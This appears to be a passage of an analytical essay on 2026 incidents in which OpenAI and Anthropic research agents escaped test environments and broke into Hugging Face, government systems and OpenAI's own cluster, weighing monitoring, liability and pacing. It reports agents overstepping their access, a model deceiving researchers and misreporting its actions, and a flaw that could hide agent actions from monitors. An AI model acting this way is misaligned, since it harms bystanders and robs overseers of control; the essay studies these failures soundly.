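The companies' statements do not include a monetary estimate of the damage. OpenAI reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research". It locked away the model mostly responsible, delayed training and moved staff to security and safety work. The accident affected OpenAI, which was using the agents, before it affected bystanders. The agents' activity took down an internal service on 4 July, and by 19 July agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

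OpenAI may even have lost more than Hugging Face did. If so, OpenAI faced more risk than outsiders did, at least from accidents of this kind, and the deterrent that Garfinkel relies on should have been strong. It did not prevent the breach, most likely because OpenAI had underestimated what its agents could do. The deterrent might also be weaker for a worse accident. If the same agents had shut down a hospital's computers, outsiders would have lost far more, but OpenAI's research might have been delayed by about the same amount.

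### Safeguards that the developers left off

In these tests the developers were also the users. They decided to run the agents, wanted the results, and chose how much protection to use. Both companies ran the agents without the safeguards they put on their public products.

Some of this was reasonable, because a filter that blocks attacks would hide the ability that the test is supposed to measure. The tests also have some value for outsiders, because developers use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release.

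The lack of monitoring is harder to justify. OpenAI already had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, and used it in many training runs but not in these tests. Monitoring would still have let the agents attack legitimate test targets. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. As with the drains at Pirbright, the work may have been worth doing, but that did not justify omitting the precaution.

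OpenAI also found that the instructions and software around its public products can make agents over a hundred times less likely to compromise computer systems during this test. In the $100 example, a hundredfold improvement would reduce the accident probability from 1% to 0.01%, well below society's threshold of 0.1%. But OpenAI made both estimates itself, after the breach, and it had improved its monitoring with hindsight. The monitoring might have done less well against behaviour nobody had seen before.

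Smaller failures preceded the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One internal team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May. The leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not realize how much the agents had been communicating with one another. They had the affected service rebuilt, and the tests resumed.

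This supports the forum member who told Garfinkel that preventing accidents depends as much on organisation as on engineering. OpenAI had already built a monitor and its staff had seen a warning, although the agents did exploit flaws that no engineer had known about. The company has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run, and responders must now pause the activity behind the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that those alerts were false.

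Outsiders have checked only part of this account. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of the breach from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and the access to OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July.

### Market failure and liability

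Several months before the breach, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, described the underlying problem. Many of the harms that AI might do would fall on third parties, so companies may not have enough incentive to prevent them. The incentive is even weaker when the harm is spread across many people, comes late or is hard to trace.

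The Anthropic cases show how hard tracing can be. The two organisations that had not noticed the intrusions learned of them only because Anthropic looked for them and admitted to them. Otherwise, they could not have sued anybody. Even a victim who knows what happened may not know who should pay. An outside company, Irregular, provided the test environment, and a misunderstanding between it and Anthropic left the environment connected to the internet. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is commendable but is not an offer to pay damages.

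Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether existing liability law can deal with such harms, partly because developers, application builders and users share responsibility for what a system does. Hugging Face's chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face's security team access to its models for defensive work. OpenAI's two statements do not mention any payment.

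Some companies have also written a version of the replaceability argument into their safety policies. According to Bengio and colleagues, these companies judge a new model by its *marginal risk*, meaning how much danger it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. This is reasonable for a single release, but small increases compound. If every new model were 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous one before it, a rule that allows 5% increases would permit every release, and after ten releases the danger would be 63% higher. Competitors can also raise the baseline for one another, so the danger can grow a lot without any one company making a large increase.

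In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models, and several leading developers have adopted common safety measures. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how effective these measures are in the long run, partly because incidents are underreported. They also found no established way to check a developer's pre-release decision that a risk is acceptable.

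The safety trend is just as uncertain. Bengio and colleagues think AI systems are, on the whole, becoming more reliable and secure. But developers cannot give numerical assurances about how often a system will fail, as makers of older safety-critical products often must, and testing has become harder because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. In the July incidents, Claude instead mistook real systems for a test. Anthropic had told it that it was in a simulation without internet access, and it mostly treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise.

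Anthropic saw it as encouraging that the newest of the three models stopped attacking after recognising that its target was real, while the oldest continued. But Anthropic warns against concluding much from three isolated incidents, and the newest model had broken into a company before it stopped.

### Calls to slow down together

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* records that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect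 the leading companies and their profits.

The critics have a point, since a common speed limit would also make it harder for newcomers to catch up. But a rule that serves incumbents' interests isn't necessarily bad. Carmakers and insurers had their own reasons for lowering the front structures of SUVs, and the change still protected other drivers.

The leaders' support is weaker evidence of what their companies will do. A company that would gain from a slower race has good reason to ask for one, but may still prefer to go at full speed until its rivals agree to slow down. Both rivals in the race calculation were in this position when the accident probability was between 1% and 3%. The White House Accord does not change this, because it sets no speed limit.

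In August, OpenAI committed to keeping its safeguards ahead of the risks, "including pacing capabilities when needed to meet that standard". This goes further than saying that everybody should slow down, because it does not depend on what rivals do. But OpenAI itself decides when the standard requires it to slow down.

By November the two companies were competing as hard as ever. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes a "heated battle" for business customers. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and said it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. Releasing a model does not in itself break a promise to pace development, since pacing permits progress as fast as safety allows. But a better score at a lower price does not show whether safety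 had kept up.

### What the companies gave up

Both companies stopped some work. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it first saw signs that Claude might have reached the internet. It also paused some training, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, on its latest models intended for release. By 26 August some research was slowly resuming, but the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

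Less than four weeks later, another OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet, this time because of a configuration error. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI did not announce that it had resumed training until 23 October, about three weeks later.

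OpenAI used the time to have agents try to escape from its restricted environments. Some reached the live internet, and the company fixed the weaknesses they had used. The Tribune quotes its conclusion that it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to use or easy to notice.

METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports they had not verified this.

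OpenAI also had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it in late September. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests and tried to deceive researchers. OpenAI said more mildly that the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what it had done. The company released an improved model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, about two and a half to seven weeks later than the release it had planned for October.

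### Why they stopped

A commercial motive is enough to explain the decision on GPT-6.1, without any concern for outsiders. A business that pays for an agent wants it to follow instructions and report truthfully, because the business will be the first to suffer if it does not. The fault that endangered bystanders also made the model a worse product, much as radioactivity made the gas from Plowshare's wells hard to sell. Competition may have strengthened this motive, since customers could have switched to Anthropic.

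The training pauses are harder to explain this way, because the models were not yet on sale. But OpenAI had its own security reason to pause, since agents that could take over one of its research clusters could also damage its work or expose its secrets.

Reputation and regulation probably mattered too. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its stock market listing until the following year. Another widely reported break-in could have worried investors. Governments had begun to complain, and Australian authorities criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to report the intrusion into their systems. Liability appears to have been the weakest pressure, since victims often did not know that anything had happened.

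Anthropic's decision to stop its tests comes closest to showing concern for bystanders. None of the three organisations had complained, and Anthropic could have fixed the problem quietly. But it began its review two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. By then Anthropic could expect journalists and officials to ask whether Claude had done anything similar, and hiding the problem would have looked far worse than disclosing it.

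All of these motives are reasons to pause, so the pauses cannot show how much each one counted. A better test would be whether a company pauses for a danger that threatens only outsiders, would not put off customers and is unlikely to become public. Such a pause would show real restraint, though outsiders might never hear about it.

The pauses count against the claim that competition makes stopping impossible. OpenAI paused without requiring its rivals to stop first, and it restarted after making its own repairs. But it lost only days or weeks, and the leading developers may be far enough ahead of most others to absorb that delay. A six-month pause would be a much harder test, because a rival could permanently win over customers in that time.

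### People who let agents act alone

Most AI users are not developers. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that more people are using agents with reduced human oversight. They leave open how this will affect liability.

A user who lets an agent act without approval saves the time it takes to check. Suppose, with invented figures, that each check takes $2 of her time and would prevent any accident. Without a check, there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that the agent does $1 million of damage to strangers and $10,000 to her. Skipping the check then saves her an average of $1.90 per task, after subtracting her own expected loss of 10 cents, and costs strangers an average of $10.

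Checking may also be less effective than this example assumes. Everett Lupton, a lawyer quoted by UA.News, argues that nobody can follow every action of an agent that makes many decisions in a short time. He recommends limiting what agents can access, keeping detailed logs and automatically shutting down agents that behave unusually. Developers are better able than most users to build these protections, and making them the default protects bystanders even when users are careless.

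Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic about users. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are costly. They had listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, and none used the kind of model behind today's chatbots. Generative AI has spread faster, but people often use it only lightly. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, yet it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

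One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples also shows the limits of this caution. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its maker's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example to explain why organisations hesitate, but these hospitals had adopted the tool before anyone discovered how poorly it worked.

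A larger difficulty comes from sorting uses of AI by how much depends on the task. Researching healthcare spending is low-stakes work that wouldn't normally need approval from a hospital board or safety regulator, but the agent that did it for OpenAI still got into four government systems. If agents can do serious harm during trivial tasks, being careful only with important ones will not be enough to protect bystanders.

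Narayanan and Kapoor also expect most of the risk to come from deploying AI rather than developing it, so they worry less about races between developers. That claim does not hold for the intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July, which happened during testing. The model mostly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was never meant for release. The claim may still be right for the economy as a whole, since Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about a technology's effects over decades.

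Narayanan and Kapoor had discussed an early example of the behaviour behind the breach. In one experiment, a program that was supposed to win a boat race instead went round in circles, hitting the same targets to collect points. Narayanan and Kapoor think that agents designed this way would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. OpenAI cites the same program as a forerunner of what its agents did to Hugging Face. It also reports that the intrusion did not improve the agents' test score, which makes them ineffective but still harmful.

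On competition, Narayanan and Kapoor agree with much of the argument about unsafe adoption. They write that companies have often raced to cut safety, as steamboat operators, meatpackers and mines did, because they could leave others to bear the consequences. Those races ended when regulation made the companies bear the consequences themselves. They find that the safer self-driving car companies have done better. Waymo was cautious and leads the field, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and shut down its robotaxi business. Four companies are too few to establish a rule, but the threat of losing a licence clearly turned some of the risk to others into a risk to the company.

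They are less worried about races between countries, because accidents mostly happen where people use the technology, so a careless country would mainly hurt itself. They compare AI to nuclear power, which did not produce an arms race. Because they leave military AI out of their analysis, their view is fairly compatible with Garfinkel's view of weapon-like systems. But even in civilian use, agents that work through the internet don't fit their argument well, because an American company's agent can cause an accident in Australia.

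Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with social media, where companies have arguably neglected safety for years. When a car hits someone, people can usually see which company's car it was, and that company's reputation suffers at once, whereas researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does. AI agents could resemble either case. Hugging Face detected the July attack itself and announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. But Australia did not hear about the agent in its systems for almost three months, and two of the organisations that Claude broke into knew only because Anthropic told them.
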